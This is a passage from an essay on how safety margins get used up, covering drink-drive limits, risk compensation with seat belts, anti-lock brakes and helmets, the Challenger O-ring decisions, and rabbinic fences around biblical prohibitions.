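There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. The participants had no time to get used to the rule, whereas a commuter has years. A threshold of 1 km/h is also stricter than Finland's 4 km/h or Estonia's old 3 km/h, which came on top of an allowance for camera error. And a real driver can aim for 46 km/h instead of 50, so that he hardly needs to take his attention off the road to check his speed.

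The study measured responses to red dots, and the researchers had not yet tested whether drivers also respond more slowly to real hazards. Victoria's crash figures show no sign that stricter cameras did more harm than good, though the other measures in the package could have masked some harm. The study is a fair argument against having no tolerance at all, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the tolerance should be 4 or 20.

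### The same cut in the alcohol limit in Utah and Scotland

Scotland lowered its drink-drive limit from 80 to 50 mg of alcohol per 100 ml of blood in December 2014. Utah made the same change, which Americans write as 0.08 to 0.05, at the end of December 2018. It was the first American state to set a limit that low.

In *Evaluation of Utah's .05 BAC Per Se Law*, a study for the federal road safety agency, Thomas, Blomberg and colleagues (2022) compared 2019, the first year under the new limit, with 2016, the last full year before the legislature passed the law. Fatal crashes per mile driven fell by 19.8% in Utah and by 5.6% in the rest of the country. In a survey, about 22% of people who drank said they had changed their behaviour, most often by arranging transport before they went out.

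In *An evaluation of the effects of lowering blood alcohol concentration limits for drivers*, Haghpanahan, Lewsey and colleagues (2019) compared weekly accident counts from 2013 to 2016, adjusted for traffic, in Scotland with those in England and Wales, where the limit stayed at 80. Scotland's own accident rate did not change after its limit was lowered, but it rose by 7% relative to the rate in England and Wales. There is no obvious way a lower limit could cause accidents, so the relative rise more likely reflects some other difference between them. Francesconi and James (2021), in *None for the Road?*, also found no effect on Scottish accidents.

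The Scottish result is the more reliable of the two. Utah had 259 fatal crashes in 2016, and chance alone can easily change that number by 16 or so from one year to the next. Part of the decline also came before the law took effect. The decline is suspiciously large, too. Drivers over 0.08 were involved in only about a fifth of Utah's road deaths, one of the lowest shares in the country. To explain the whole 14-point difference from other states, the law would have had to prevent most of those deaths, or many involving drivers with less alcohol in their blood. It may well have saved lives, but probably too few to account for the whole difference.

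Weak enforcement is the usual explanation for Scotland's disappointing result. A speed camera measures every car that passes, but hardly any driver takes a breath test on a given night. British police can stop any car, but they may demand a test only if they suspect drinking, see a traffic offence or attend an accident. A driver with 60 mg of alcohol per 100 ml of blood may show no sign of it, so lowering the limit to 50 did little to raise his chance of being caught. The effective limit may therefore have barely changed.

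This doesn't explain why Utah did better, since American police also need grounds for suspicion before they test a driver, and arrests in Utah did not rise sharply. Publicity may have made some difference. Utah's law was the first of its kind in the country, and people argued about it for 21 months before it took effect, although Scotland advertised its change too. Besides weak enforcement, Francesconi and James point to the lack of cheap alternatives to driving. The Utah survey fits that explanation, because the most common change drinkers reported was arranging a lift.

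The two laws also affected drivers differently depending on how much they drank. Someone who used to stop after two pints to stay under 80 mg now has to stop after one, much as a haulier adjusts his load. A man who drives home with 150 mg in his blood was already over the old limit, so the lower one gives him no new reason to stop. It could still change his behaviour if it persuades people to decide, before their first drink, to leave the car at home.

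There is little sign that the lower drink-drive limit changed drinkers' behaviour in Scotland. Single-vehicle crashes at night, which often involve heavy drinking, did not fall. Alcohol sales dropped by 0.7% in pubs and restaurants and did not change in shops, so some moderate drinkers may have had one fewer drink before driving home. Utah's figures count every fatal crash, including those in which everybody was sober, so they can't show which drinkers changed their behaviour.

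## Seat belts, anti-lock brakes and risk compensation

Like a lower speed limit, a seat belt widens a driver's safety margin, but it does so by helping the driver survive a crash rather than by restricting how they drive. Belted drivers can respond to this protection by driving faster, following more closely or paying less attention, often without breaking any law. Researchers call this response risk compensation, and it uses up part or all of the safety gained.

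Risk compensation is more worrying than relocation. A haulier who loads right up to a lowered limit still does no damage, but a driver who speeds up because he feels protected moves back towards the danger itself. He also endangers pedestrians, whom his seat belt does not protect.

The idea is older than the seat-belt laws. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, quotes a 1938 paper in which Gibson and Crooks argued that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer. They thought a driver soon learns that he can stop in less space, and so leaves less.

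### Two theories of how much people spend

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman modeled drivers as weighing their safety against what he called driving intensity, which includes speed, thrills and recklessness and raises their chance of dying. Suppose a driver's risk of death is 10 in 100,000 a year, and a new device cuts deaths per crash by 40%. If he drives as before, his risk falls to 6. But a little extra speed now adds 40% less risk than it did before, so he will probably drive somewhat faster and end up above 6, just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls. The model doesn't determine how far above 6 he ends up. He may stop at 7, which makes him both faster and safer than before, or return to 10 if he cares a great deal about speed.

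The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim, known as risk homeostasis. He thought that people have a target level of risk and keep adjusting their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches it. If the driver's target is 10 and the device makes his risk feel like only 6, he will drive more dangerously until it feels like 10 again. On this view, belts and better roads have no lasting effect on the accident rate. Only measures that lower the target do, such as rewards for drivers who haven't crashed.

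The standard illustration is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped sharply at first, but accident rates returned to their earlier levels within a year. Wilde argues that the change made the roads feel dangerous, so people drove very carefully until they got used to it. That seems right, but the fact that frightened drivers take more care for a while doesn't show whether drivers with better protection take enough extra risk to cancel its benefit.

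Faster driving after a safety measure is consistent with both theories, so a better test is whether deaths fall and stay down. A lasting fall is consistent with Peltzman's model but not with Wilde's, unless the measure also lowered people's target level of risk. That exception makes Wilde's theory hard to refute because, as Vrolix notes, he gave no method for measuring the target.

### The arithmetic of the offset

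If a device cuts deaths per crash by a share *d*, and drivers respond by crashing more often by a share *c*, then

**occupant deaths after ÷ occupant deaths before = (1 − d) × (1 + c)**

With *d* at 40% and *c* at 20%, occupant deaths fall to 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 of their earlier level, a drop of 28%. The extra crashes cancel 12 of the 40 percentage points, or 30% of the protection. They cancel all of it when *c* = *d* ÷ (1 − *d*), which here means 67% more crashes. Weaker protection is easier to cancel. If a device cuts deaths per crash by 10%, an 11% increase in crashes is enough.

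Pedestrians get none of the protection, so their deaths rise by the full 20%. The effect on the total depends on how many of the dead were outside a car. In the United States in the 1980s and 1990s, roughly 35,000 vehicle occupants and 5,000 other people died on the roads each year. Starting from those numbers:

| Increase in crashes | Occupant deaths | Other deaths | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
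| 0% | −40% | 0% | −35% |
| 20% | −28% | +20% | −22% |
| 54% | −8% | +54% | 0% |
| 67% | 0% | +67% | +8% |

In a country where half of those killed are pedestrians and cyclists, the total stops falling once crashes rise by 25%. The device would then still cut occupant deaths by a quarter, and everybody outside the cars would pay for it. (The calculation assumes that the extra crashes are no more severe than the old ones and hit pedestrians just as often.)

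If crash risk doubles with every extra 5 km/h, as Kloeden and his colleagues found in 60 km/h zones, a driver would cancel all this protection by going less than 4 km/h faster. Nobody watching from the pavement would notice the difference, so researchers have to count crashes and deaths instead of judging whether belted drivers look reckless.

### Peltzman's study and its critics

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts, padded dashboards, dual brakes, windshields that are hard to break through and steering columns that absorb part of the impact, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Peltzman used the years before regulation to project how many people would have died without it, allowing for income, speed, alcohol, the number of young drivers and the cost of accidents. He then compared the projection with actual deaths, using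 data from 1947 to 1972. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he was most confident in, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". He also found more pedestrian deaths and more accidents that damaged property.

Peltzman's claim about driver behaviour was more modest. The abstract of *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) describes the evidence as broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking". The claim that this increase completely offset the safety gains therefore rests mainly on his projection of deaths without regulation, which covers one country with a single change of policy. If that projection was too low, the regulations would look useless even though they worked.

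Later researchers with better data mostly found that the regulations worked. Crandall and Graham (1984), whose study Vrolix describes, extended the series to 1981 and accounted for car weight, the share of trucks and the kinds of road people drove on. They found some increase in pedestrian and cyclist deaths, but far too small to cancel the fall in occupant deaths. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset.

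Leon Robertson, who had published a critique of Peltzman in 1977, later compared individual vehicles instead of national totals. In *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981), he used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978 and allowed for the vehicles' type and age. He estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. The regulated cars also killed somewhat fewer pedestrians and cyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman found. People who drive newer cars may differ from those who drive older ones in ways that the records don't show, so the exact figure is doubtful, but the error would have to be very large for the standards to have prevented no deaths.

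### What happened when states required seat belts

Britain made seat belts compulsory in January 1983, and the first results looked much as Peltzman would have expected. According to Vrolix, Harvey and Durbin (1986) found that casualties among car drivers had fallen by 23%, but estimated that pedestrian deaths had risen by 7.8% and cyclist deaths by 13.4%. They were rightly cautious about blaming the belts, because they were studying a single law change in a single country, and anything else that changed there in 1983 could have caused the increases.

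American states passed their seat belt laws at different times, which allows a better comparison. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, using data on how many people wore belts. When they compared deaths with belt use without accounting for lasting differences between states, higher belt use went with more deaths both inside and outside cars. This was because people are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous, and Cohen and Einav think this misled several earlier researchers into seeing risk compensation.

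To deal with the problem, they first estimated how much each type of law raised belt use, then measured how deaths changed with that increase alone. States seem to have timed their laws for political reasons, so the timing shouldn't depend on how dangerous the roads were. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt (primary enforcement) raised belt use by about 22 percentage points. Laws that let them fine only drivers they had stopped for something else raised it by about 11 points. More belt use clearly reduced occupant deaths and had no statistically significant effect on the deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

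Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2019 and newer statistical methods. Primary laws were associated with 5 to 9% fewer occupant deaths, and most of the estimates for people outside cars were again close to zero. However, in one version of Cohen and Einav's analysis, primary laws were associated with about 9% more deaths outside cars, which they could not explain. That result was no longer statistically significant in the longer series. But when Anderson and his colleagues gave populous states more weight, a switch to primary enforcement was associated with more such deaths in three of four versions of the analysis.

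The lack of a statistically significant effect also doesn't show that there was no effect. Suppose a primary law raises belt use from 31%, the average before states passed their laws, to 53%. The margin of error in one of the two main versions of Cohen and Einav's analysis would then include anything from a 14% fall in deaths among people outside cars to an 11% rise. Each state has too few of these deaths for the analysis to detect a small amount of compensation.

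Occupant deaths provide a second check. Belts cut the risk of death in the front seats by 40 to 50%, so the same rise in belt use should reduce occupant deaths by about 11 or 12% if driving did not change. The actual reduction was 5 to 9%. A rise in crashes of only 3 to 7% would explain the gap, in which case riskier driving would have cancelled between about a fifth and just over half of the expected reduction.

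Much of the gap probably arises because careful people, who seldom crash, are more likely to obey a belt law, while some people at greater risk still don't wear belts. In any case, the fall in occupant deaths is hard to reconcile with full homeostasis. Wilde would have expected the fall to fade, but in the event-study estimates of Anderson and colleagues, it was at least as large four or more years after a primary law took effect as at the start.

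### Munich's taxis

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) keep the wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver can still steer. They performed very well on test tracks. In the early 1980s, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested them on Munich taxis (*Improved safety through improved technical measures*). Drivers got taxis with or without ABS at random, so cautious drivers could not skew the results by choosing the safer cars.

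The taxis with ABS had slightly more accidents than the others, though the difference could easily be chance. Their drivers went faster, took corners more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and more often got into situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. Data from a further year also showed no overall difference in accidents, but the ABS taxis had more accidents than the others on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most. This study has the strongest design of the main tests of compensation, and it suggests that riskier driving offset roughly all of the brakes' safety benefit.

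However, taxi drivers have unusually good reasons to compensate. They drive all day, so they soon learn what their brakes can do, and a faster trip leaves time for another fare. The result is probably close to the upper end of what ordinary drivers would do. In Oslo, researchers filmed taxis on the way to the airport and found that those with ABS followed the car in front at 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 for those without. At 80 km/h that is about 13 metres closer.

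Crash records for ordinary cars are more mixed. Evans and Gerrish (1996), one of many ABS studies in Vrolix's review, found that on wet roads cars with ABS were 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. That increase need not involve compensation, because a following driver with worse brakes is more likely to hit a car that stops sooner. On dry roads, ABS cars were 23% more likely to hit the moving car in front, which suggests their drivers were going faster or following too closely.

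In Australia, Delaney and Newstead (2004) found that cars with ABS had fewer collisions with other vehicles but about 36% more crashes in which the car ran off the road, with no net change. Risk compensation is one possible reason for the increase. Another is that ABS lets a panicking driver steer while braking hard, which may take the car off the road, whereas a car with locked wheels would slide straight on.

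Farmer and colleagues (1997) compared General Motors models before and after ABS became standard. The cars with ABS were involved in significantly fewer crashes that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles, while crashes that killed their own occupants rose by 24%. Unlike a seat belt, which protects only its wearer, better brakes also protect people in front of the car, so even a driver who takes more risks may leave pedestrians no worse off.

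Drivers may respond to the added safety of driver-assistance systems by watching the road less rather than by driving faster. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Rudin-Brown and Parker (2004) had 18 people drive on a closed track and press the brake when the brake lights of the car ahead came on. With the system on, they reacted within a safe time about a third less often. In another experiment, four of twelve drivers hit the car ahead when the system failed. These small trials of early systems are evidence that drivers can become less attentive, but they don't measure how current systems affect the death rate.

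### Bicycle helmets

*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether cyclists take more risks when wearing a helmet. Eighteen did not support the idea, three had mixed results and two supported it. In ten studies, helmeted cyclists rode more safely.

That is a clear majority, but a count gives a weak study as much weight as a strong one. In surveys and crash records, it is also hard to separate the effect of the helmet from differences between the people who buy one and those who don't. Cautious people are more likely to wear helmets, so helmet wearers would look safer even if the helmet made each of them ride a little faster. The count is therefore good evidence against a large offset, but it does little to rule out a small one.

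Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, avoided this problem by choosing who wore the helmet. They gave some participants a helmet and others a baseball cap, each fitted with a device they described as an eye tracker. The helmet group scored higher on laboratory measures of risk taking, although the tasks involved no danger that a helmet could protect against.

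This is a strange kind of compensation, because in Peltzman's model people take more risk when protection has reduced the harm they expect from it, and in Gamble and Walker's experiment it had not. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article about drugs that prevent HIV infection, distinguishes risk compensation from disinhibition, in which people lose some of their restraint about risk, as drunk people do. Gamble and Walker's result looks closer to disinhibition. It may not carry over from a laboratory task to a busy road.

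### When people compensate

James Hedlund, in a lecture to injury-prevention researchers in 2000, described compensation as people "using up" their extra safety through riskier actions. Vrolix summarises the four conditions that he thought made it likely:

- People notice the protection.
- It affects them, for example by making them feel safer or by making the task easier.
- They have a motive to change their behaviour.
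- They are free to change it.

Munich's taxi drivers meet all four conditions. They could feel the brakes working, the car handled better, speed earned them money, and nobody was controlling how they took corners. Seat belts are a weaker case. New wearers notice the belt, and in a Dutch experiment people who normally went without one drove faster when they had to wear it. But a belt doesn't make a car easier to drive, and habitual wearers probably forget about it. Several researchers in Vrolix's review therefore expect more compensation for devices that prevent crashes than for those that only reduce injuries. Drivers learn how well their brakes work through daily use, but most never have a crash that tests their airbag.

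Airbags should therefore cause hardly any compensation. Yet Peterson and Hoffer (1994) compared insurance claims for 87 car models and found that injury claims got relatively worse for models that had just acquired airbags. When they and a colleague added later years, the effect appeared in two of the four year-to-year comparisons. This pattern could be due to chance or to a change in who bought those cars. Gamble and Walker's experiment challenges Hedlund's first condition more directly, because their participants had no reason to think of the helmet as protection.

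The conditions are useful for guessing where to look for compensation, but they are loose enough to fit most results afterwards. If helmeted cyclists don't ride faster, one can always say they had no motive to. Freedom to change behavior is the easiest condition to check in advance, and the only one a government can readily change. On a road with strict speed cameras, a driver can't compensate for wearing a seat belt by speeding, although he can still do so by looking at his phone.

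### How much protection is left, and who pays

Wilde's followers and those who dismiss compensation disagree partly because they measure different things. Evidence for compensation often comes from behaviour, such as shorter following distances in Oslo, while evidence against it comes mostly from deaths. Both can be right, as in the worked example, where drivers crash 20% more often but die 28% less often. Evidence that people drive differently with a device therefore doesn't rule out that it saves lives, or vice versa.

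Critics of the full-offset claim have the stronger case, at least for seat belts. *Give PrEP a chance* goes further and calls Peltzman's results erroneous, and Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018) criticize "a false conclusion and uncritical citations" in the subtitle of *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*. But the Munich experiment is a good reason not to call compensation a myth.

The offset differs so much between belts and brakes that a single average for all protective devices would mean little. For belts, it is probably well below half and may be close to zero. There is little sign of any offset for bicycle helmets. For early anti-lock brakes, it seems to have been nearly complete among taxi drivers, and crash records for ordinary cars often point to a small net benefit or none.

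A driver who offsets some of a seat belt's protection by driving faster gets home sooner and, if Peltzman's model is right, prefers it that way. The pedestrian he passes gets nothing in return for the extra risk. Suppose a primary belt law in every American state cut occupant deaths by 7% instead of the expected 11 or 12%, and compensation explained the whole gap. Crashes would then be about 5% more frequent. With 35,000 occupants and 5,000 other people dying each year, the law would prevent about 2,450 deaths among occupants and cause about 250 among other people.

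## The space shuttle's O-rings and the erosion of a safety factor

NASA used up a safety margin on the space shuttle through formal reviews, whereas drivers with better brakes use up theirs individually and mostly without noticing. At reviews before launches, engineers and managers repeatedly judged the damage that earlier flights had done to rubber seals acceptable. They justified these decisions in terms of safety factors.

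### The factor of safety

A factor of safety is the load a part can bear divided by the load engineers expect it to bear. The example bridge can bear 40 tons and has a limit of 30, so its factor is 1.33. The usual factor for aircraft structures is 1.5. The Code of Federal Regulations applies it to the limit load, which is the heaviest load designers expect in service. If a violent gust could put 100 tons on a wing, the wing has to carry 150.

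The wing must also carry the 100 tons without damage. The 2008 rules for small aircraft in the Code of Federal Regulations required a structure to bear its limit load without harmful permanent changes of shape. The factor of 1.5 therefore describes the spare strength of a part that is still intact under the expected load. The Code requires designers to work out a special factor for a part if they are unsure of its strength or expect it to deteriorate before its normal replacement.

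### What the seals were for

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the pad. Each was a stack of steel cases full of fuel, and the joints between the cases had to be sealed to keep burning gas from escaping. Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, put two rubber O-rings in each joint, one behind the other, with putty in front to keep the heat away. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings, according to *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the 1986 report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

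The second ring was a backup in case the first one failed. But when Thiokol filled a case with water under pressure in 1977, the joint bent open instead of closing as the designers had calculated, and later tests showed that the second ring could lose contact with the metal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. NASA added thicker shims and larger rings but kept the joint. In December 1982, Marshall formally conceded that the joint had no dependable backup. NASA's rules required one, so managers signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch, though many of them continued to rely on the second ring.

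### How erosion became acceptable

After each flight, ships recovered the boosters from the sea and engineers took the joints apart. The Commission traced what the engineers found and what happened afterward.

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches | No mention at the next flight's readiness review |
| February 1984 | Erosion of primary rings in two joints | "Acceptable", because a ring could lose more and still seal |
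| January 1985 | Gas got past primary rings; heat reached a secondary ring for the first time | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches; the secondary lost 0.032 | A formal constraint on launches, waived for six flights in a row |

The 1984 argument was that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, by Thiokol's calculation, and that a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed in a laboratory test. Even if both numbers were right, the safety factor was 1.06, like posting a limit of nearly 38 tons on the 40-ton bridge. Then the nozzle ring lost almost twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, explained that the calculation applied only to a ring that had sealed, and this one hadn't. That may be true, but then the maximum excluded the most dangerous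 case, a ring that fails to seal.

NASA was also adding to the damage by checking the seals. Before launch, technicians pumped air between the two rings to see whether they leaked. Higher pressure made the check more reliable, but it also blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas could later reach the rings. About 12% of flights had trouble in the nozzle joints when the check was done at 50 pounds per square inch, compared with 56% at 100 pounds and 88% at 200. Engineers at both organizations knew of the connection but kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be certain that each ring could seal.

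### The night before the launch

Challenger was due to fly on 28 January 1986, after a night of hard frost. The coldest launch so far, in January 1985, had taken place with the rings at 53°F and had produced some of the worst damage. A booster joint has to seal in a fraction of a second, and cold rubber is slow to spring back. In Thiokol's bench tests, a squeezed ring at 100°F stayed in contact with metal plates as they moved apart. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

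On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch with the rings below 53°F. The Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* recounts the argument through participants' testimony. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation, but said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that the company was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it.

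The engineers' evidence had gaps. Gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest against launching, admitted that he couldn't put a number on his concern. But the participants compared only the flights with damage, which showed no clear pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damaged seals between the cases, compared with all four of the flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. (The Commission chose the dividing line after the accident, which makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it was.)

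Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. One told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They concluded that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary didn't. Thiokol withdrew its objection. The next morning, with the rings at about 31°F, a joint in the right booster failed. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people on board died.

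### Feynman's objection

The "safety factor of three" came from comparing a flight with an experiment. On the flight of January 1985, gas had eaten a third of the way to the centre of a ring, and in the experiment a ring had failed only when it was cut all the way to the centre. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, thought this a misuse of the term. If a bridge is built to carry a certain load without damage, and that load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three, even if it is still standing, because it has already failed to carry the load as designed.

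The O-rings' designers allowed for no erosion, so in Feynman's view any erosion showed that they had misunderstood the joint. The depth of past damage could indicate the remaining margin only if the next flight did about the same damage, and nobody knew why only some flights damaged the rings. Thiokol's mathematical model was little help because it relied on a curve fitted to data on a similar material, and some of the measured points lay at twice the value on the curve. If the model's predicted maximum of 0.090 inches were wrong by the same factor, erosion could reach 0.180 inches, more than the 0.125 inches a ring had lost without failing in the most favourable test.

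Feynman found the same habit in the shuttle's main engines, where the safety factor applied to running time. Under a rule that NASA seems to have borrowed from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, a part could fly for half as long as two samples had run without failing. Then cracks appeared in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Half of that is about 690 seconds, but NASA set the limit at 1,375. It could say that no engine had failed, because it now counted only a broken blade as a failure, whereas the FAA counted a crack. Later tests found cracks after 1,150 seconds.

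### How accepted damage becomes the baseline

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. On her account, engineers at first saw erosion as a departure from the design. Then they explained it, argued for flying with it, and began judging new damage against the damage they had already accepted. Each step was small and went through the proper reviews, so nobody had to break a rule or knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

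The Commission's evidence fits much of this account. Mulloy testified that reviewers asked whether the latest damage lay within their "experience base", meaning what they had seen in earlier flights and tests. Under that standard, damage no worse than the previous worst counts as routine, and each new record raises the limit. But not everyone came to accept the damage as normal. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned his superiors in writing that a failed joint could kill the crew, and in October another Thiokol engineer opened a report on the stalled repair effort with the word "HELP!"

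Commercial and time pressure help to explain why such warnings made so little difference. *Risk management in a dynamic society*, by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997), describes an organization that can operate anywhere within three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, overloads its staff if it crosses the second, and has accidents if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, and workers save effort to stay away from the second. Both tend to move operations towards the third. Safety campaigns push in the opposite direction, and an error margin separates the perceived limit from the real one.

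An organization can see its spending and its staff's fatigue every week, but it may find the accident boundary only by crossing it. The margin can also shrink in several places at once. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, harbours and timetable. Each was trying to run one part of the business efficiently, and none could see how much of the ship's margin the others had already used.

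The shuttle programme was under this kind of pressure. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice to accommodate a major customer, and Mulloy had asked whether a 53°F rule might delay the launch until April. But Rasmussen's model explains accidents better than it predicts them. It gives the direction of drift but not its speed, and many organizations under the same pressures never have a disaster.

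Rasmussen's model suggests a more serious problem than the relocation objection does. The haulier pushes against a limit set by the county, but at NASA the people under pressure to launch also decided how much damage was acceptable, so the pressure changed the limit. Fisheries ministers do something similar when they set quotas above scientific advice, but the advice they exceed is at least published.

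### Why success weakens the case for a margin

By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. According to Feynman, NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, and the working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. A run of 24 safe flights was almost certain if the managers were right, but it was still 79% likely if the engineers were right, so the record hardly favours either estimate. With 95% confidence, the record alone rules out only a risk above about 12% per flight.

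People seldom treat a run of successes as such weak evidence. Every safe flight makes the margin look less necessary, while keeping it still requires the same delays and repairs. A margin that works also prevents the accidents that would have shown why it was there. Feynman compared the reviewers' reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is no reason to be calmer about the next. The comparison is slightly unfair, because engineers who don't know the odds of failure do learn something from a safe flight. But the burnt rings that came back from the flights were much better evidence than the crews' safe return.

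### When it is right to revise a margin

Mulloy could reply that engineers are supposed to revise margins as they learn. A new machine never behaves exactly as its designers expect, and an agency that stopped flying at every surprise would hardly ever fly. The original standard of no erosion may well have been stricter than necessary, since rings with deep cuts did seal in tests. Missouri's deduction for steel that nobody can see would likewise be wasteful once somebody found the bridge's drawings.

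This is right in principle, and Feynman describes a case where it might apply. The FAA was considering giving aircraft engines credit for the time a crack takes to grow into a break, but only after careful analysis with known models, within a known range of experience and with thoroughly tested materials. NASA's managers made much the same argument about their turbine blades without meeting any of these conditions.

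Anyone who narrows a margin therefore needs a model of the hazard that has passed tests it could have failed. Thiokol's erosion model failed when applied to the nozzle joint, and it never covered the effects of cold. Mulloy had two tests in which a ring sealed at 30°F, but they used a laboratory fixture instead of a real joint with putty. A better model might have justified flying with some erosion in warm weather and still ruled out a launch at 31°F.

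People also need a record of why the margin exists, or they can't tell whether the reason still holds. Some documents at Thiokol and Marshall kept describing the joint as having a backup long after NASA had decided it didn't. The July 1985 constraint never appeared in the briefing papers for later flights, and five days before Challenger's last launch somebody mistakenly marked the erosion problem as closed. An 18-page analysis of the cold January 1985 flight had become a single chart, with no mention of temperature, by the time it reached the top level of review. Nobody told the senior officials who approved Challenger's last launch about the engineers' objection about cold seals.

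The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is incomplete, as it usually is the night before a launch. At a normal review, Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, as Boisjoly told the Commission, the engineers felt they had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Putting the burden on those who want to launch will sometimes ground a shuttle that would have flown safely. But the opposite rule requires proof that engineers can't supply when a part fails only some of the time. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that a proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of the six joints held.

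## Rabbinic fences around biblical prohibitions

Rabbis have argued for some two thousand years about which prohibitions come from the Bible and which their predecessors added as a margin, whereas NASA lost track of why some of its safety rules existed. The rabbis also have rules about how far the additions may go.

Jewish law distinguishes biblical commandments, which rabbis find in the Torah (the first five books of the Bible) or trace to the oral tradition they believe came with it, from rabbinic laws, which the sages enacted on their own authority. In the first lines of Avot, a book of sayings in the Mishnah (a law collection from around 200 CE), the Men of the Great Assembly, an early council of sages, advise their successors to be patient in judgement, raise many disciples and "make a fence round the Torah" (as translated on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts).

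A rabbinic fence is a safety margin between the hazard line, which is the act that biblical law forbids, and the rule line, which is the wider prohibition that the sages decreed. For a believer the breach is itself the harm, so nobody has to wait for later damage to know that harm has occurred. The hazard line is also fairly easy to find, unlike the smallest safe stock of hake. Dawn comes at a known time, and a man can find out whether a woman is his aunt. The sages built most of their fences because people forget, fall asleep and confuse one case with another.

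### Three fences

| Fence | Biblical line | Rabbinic line | What the sages feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening Shema | Recite it before dawn | Recite it before midnight | A tired man lies down first and sleeps all night |
| Uncle's former wife | Do not marry her if the uncle is your father's brother by the same father | Do not marry her if they share only a mother either | People call both households "the uncle's" and mix them up |
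| Sabbath lamp | Do not tilt an oil lamp to feed the flame | Do not read by its light | The reader tilts it out of habit |

Jews recite the Shema, a prayer made up of biblical verses, every evening and morning. In the Mishnah's tractate Berakhot (Sefaria), the sages allow the evening Shema until midnight, and Rabban Gamaliel allows it until dawn. When his sons came home late from a wedding feast without having recited it, he told them that they still had to if dawn had not broken. The passage concludes that the sages said midnight to keep people far from transgression. Posen Library's *On the Mishnah, Tractate Berakhot* adds that the law follows Rabban Gamaliel.

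The Talmud, which records later rabbis' debates about the Mishnah, describes how someone could miss the prayer. In My Jewish Learning's version, *Berakhot 4*, a man comes home from the field and tells himself that he will eat a little, drink a little and sleep a little before he prays, but he sleeps until morning.

As the relocation objection predicts, a man who used to put the prayer off until just before dawn may now put it off until just before midnight. But if he lies down at eight, intending to get up at eleven, and wakes at three, he has missed the sages' deadline and can still meet the biblical one. If he sleeps through the night, the fence helps only if it persuaded him to pray before he lay down.

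The margin protects even someone who deliberately ignores the fence. Under Isaac Alfasi's eleventh-century code, translated in *berachot 9a 4b* (2012), a man may not deliberately delay the Shema until after midnight, but if he does, he fulfils his duty by reciting it before dawn. The Talmud's rabbis still thought that anyone who disregarded them on this point deserved death, according to Hadran's *Berakhot 4*.

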